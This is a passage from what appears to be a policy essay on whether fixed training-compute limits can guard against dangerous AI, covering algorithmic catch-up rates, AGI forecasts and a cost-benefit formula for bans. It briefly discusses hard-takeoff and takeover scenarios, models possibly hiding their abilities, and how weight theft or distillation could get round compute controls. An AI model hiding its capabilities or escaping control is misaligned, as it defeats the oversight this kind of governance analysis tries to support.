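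This correction depends on two uncertain premises. Companies haven't disclosed the size of their 2026 runs, and the newest models may already meet the research bar. METR already attributes most of a rough doubling of Anthropic's pace to AI doing research. *2027*, by The Random Archivist, reports that OpenAI has rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement. A High rating doesn't mean that the model could produce a catastrophically capable successor, but it makes it harder to be confident that models haven't met the bar yet.

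### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula, like Tom Davidson's model for Open Philanthropy, assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough from the start and that better software only lowers the amount needed. Someone who gives a 20% chance that an essential ingredient was missing in 2023 and won't be found by 2029 should multiply the unconditional figures by 0.8. At tenfold progress, the chance for 2026 to 2029 then falls from 41% to 31%.

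A more basic problem with the 60-fold row is that it applies a catch-up rate to new capabilities, and there is little reason to think they arrive that fast.

Barnett's threshold also differs from dangerous AGI. *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* dates transformative AI to the first year in which world output or energy use exceeds its previous peak by 30%, or fewer than a billion people remain alive. Barnett defines the compute requirement as the size of the largest training run in the year before that, assuming nobody acts to delay transformative AI. But the largest run may be much bigger than necessary, and an AI could be dangerous long before it had much effect on world output. Both differences suggest that dangerous AGI would take less compute than his median estimate, though we can't tell from them how much less.

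Finally, a run with enough compute might not cause a catastrophe. Barnett thought there was less than a 20% chance of a "hard takeoff", in which one system quickly becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined. If the chance of sufficient compute is 16%, the chance of catastrophe through a hard takeoff is at most about 3%, even if every hard takeoff ends in catastrophe. Other routes to catastrophe would add to the total, while good safeguards would reduce it.

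### How a fixed limit ages

Catch-up rates are the right way to judge a law that keeps the same threshold every year. The table shows how much compute a developer would need in 2026 to match what 10^26 FLOP could have achieved in 2023, and what renting the chips would cost at $2 per H100-hour. It also shows how long it would be before a 10^26 FLOP run could reproduce a dangerous system that first took 10^28 FLOP.

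| Efficiency gain per year | FLOP needed in 2026 | Chip rental | Wait from 10^28 to 10^26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3-fold | 4 × 10^24 | $5 million | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 10^23 | $140,000 | 2 years |
| 60-fold | 5 × 10^20 | $640 | 1.1 years |

The last row can be checked against GPT-4, which was released in March 2023 and took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If algorithmic progress had cut the compute needed 60-fold a year since then, a developer could have matched GPT-4 in March 2026 with about 10^20 FLOP. That is less than a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in 2020, and no known model trained on so little compute comes close to GPT-4. Progress that fast may have occurred for some capabilities over short periods, but it can't have lasted three years for all of them.

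At tenfold annual progress, a legislature would have had to lower its threshold from 10^26 to 10^23 FLOP by 2026 to keep covering the capabilities it had in mind in 2023. Far more companies and universities could have afforded a run above that lower threshold. *The Closing Window* points out that governments would also become unable to monitor the hardware, because smaller runs fit on clusters that nobody tracks. It predicts that compute limits will eventually become unworkable if algorithms keep improving, for example once a single consumer graphics card is enough.

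Distillation could shorten the wait in the last column. If DistilBERT's 3% ratio held at this size, a developer with access to the 10^28 FLOP system could immediately make a close copy with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Reducing that to 10^26 FLOP would take a year if algorithms improved threefold a year, or about six months if they improved tenfold a year.

Someone who obtained the finished model wouldn't need to train anything. The parameters of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, according to *The Closing Window*. A model that needs 10,000 or more chips to train can run on a few, and developers make many copies during ordinary training. If a government ordered a company to delete a dangerous model, nobody could yet prove to a rival country that every copy was gone. So a ban on 10^26 FLOP runs wouldn't stop people who could steal or download the 10^28 FLOP model.

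### What forecasters expect

Published AGI forecasts differ by more than twenty years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* surveyed a panel in April and May 2026, and the median expert date for AGI was 2050. The survey used a demanding definition, under which the AI must outperform a top-10% expert in 90% of non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost (Lee, 2026, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*). Forecasters on the website Metaculus expect AGI much sooner. Early in 2026 they gave it a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). In July the site's median for the first general AI system was October 2032.

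Forecasts that put AGI soonest have changed quickly. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario in which AGI arrived in 2027. In February 2026 it judged that progress had run at about two thirds of the expected pace and moved its date to between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). After METR's report on Anthropic, the group moved back towards 2027. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi disagrees with the group's latest update and puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. If nobody acts to slow development, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) describes experts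 who think superintelligent AI could arrive in 2027.

Forecasters' recent track records favour the shorter dates. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had expected the slowest progress. AI experts were more accurate but still underestimated its speed, as did Todd, while company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. However, a group can underestimate progress over 18 months and still be right about a date decades away, if the hardest parts come last.

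In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam thinks benchmarks overstate the length of the tasks AI can complete in real work, because data on internal use at OpenAI and Google show it completing much shorter ones. Between June and October 2026, the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than in the 2027 scenario or on METR's trend. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail, so his evidence doesn't cover the company where METR found the acceleration.

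Almost all these forecasters assume that training runs will keep growing, so their dates are too early for a run held at 10^26 FLOP. In the worked example, suppose the biggest run grows tenfold between 2026 and 2029, to 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP, and that no run has been enough so far. With Barnett's median, the chance that the biggest run is enough by 2029 is 30% if algorithms improve threefold a year and 70% if they improve tenfold. For a 10^26 run, the chance is less than 1% at the threefold rate and 29% at the tenfold rate. If a 10^28 run automated AI research in 2027, catch-up progress of 10- to 20-fold a year would let a 10^26 run match it around 2029.

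Small differences in stated probabilities deserve little weight. Barnett's essay gave transformative AI a 2% chance of arriving before 2030. After a critic objected, he raised it to 5% and then to 18%, although his underlying view had hardly moved. The software he used to draw the distribution couldn't show a sharp rise after 2026 without also raising the earlier years. He said 3–6% would have been about right. The critic had compared his 2% with 28% from a version of Davidson's model whose median requirement was 10^31, ten times lower than Barnett's. In the formula above, that tenfold difference raises the chance in 2023 from 2% to 5%, so most of the gap must have come from other assumptions. Barnett named regulation, wars, slow progress in robotics and the chance that the whole model was wrong.

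### How large a chance is meaningful

Even people who expect the next models to be safe may think the risk is too high. In 2025, one online writer listed four ways that this expectation could be badly wrong for models such as GPT-6: scaling laws might fail, current models might be hiding their abilities, a takeover might require less ability than expected, or something else might be wrong. The writer gave each a probability of at least 0.1% and concluded that the next generation had at least a 0.4% chance of setting humanity on a path to extinction.

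This isn't really a lower bound, because scaling laws could fail without anyone dying. The chance of each mistake has to be multiplied by the chance that it leads to extinction. GPT-6 Astra has since come out without a catastrophe, but that hardly tests the estimate, since the writer put the chance of a safe outcome at up to 99.6%.

Whether 0.4% or 9% is a meaningful chance depends on what people would do about it. The earlier comparison of expected costs can be extended to a restriction that removes only a share f of the risk. With q the chance that a run is enough, r the chance that catastrophe follows, L the loss and B the cost of the restriction, the restriction is worthwhile if

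q > B / (r × f × L)

Suppose that preventing a death is worth $1 million, that the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, and that a ban costs $1 trillion and removes all the risk. If r is 10%, the ban is worthwhile if q exceeds about 0.1%. If r is 0.1%, q has to exceed 12%. So two people who put q at 9% for the next three years can reasonably disagree about whether to support a ban. If larger runs continue elsewhere, f is small and the required q rises for both.

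A reporting rule needs much less justification. If it costs $100 million and removes only 1% of the risk, it is worthwhile at an r of 10% once q exceeds about one in 80,000. The formula can't measure values anywhere near that small, because the result there depends on the assumed shape of the distribution's tail, and nobody has evidence about that shape.

*The Closing Window* argues that governments should act before the probability is high, because some changes are almost impossible to reverse. Nobody can make researchers forget an efficient algorithm, and a model may become too dangerous to contain without any visible sign. Governments that wait for better evidence may therefore lose the option to act. The paper recommends measures that keep a later halt possible, such as tracking chips, developing ways to monitor them, and requiring companies to report capabilities, and it describes their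 costs as relatively small.

A ban on large runs is harder to justify on the same grounds, because it could create a new danger. If chip production continued while runs stayed at 10^26 FLOP, anyone who broke the ban, or the first company to train after it ended, could increase training compute by several orders of magnitude at once, with no intermediate models to learn from. Limiting chip production as well would reduce that danger but raise B.
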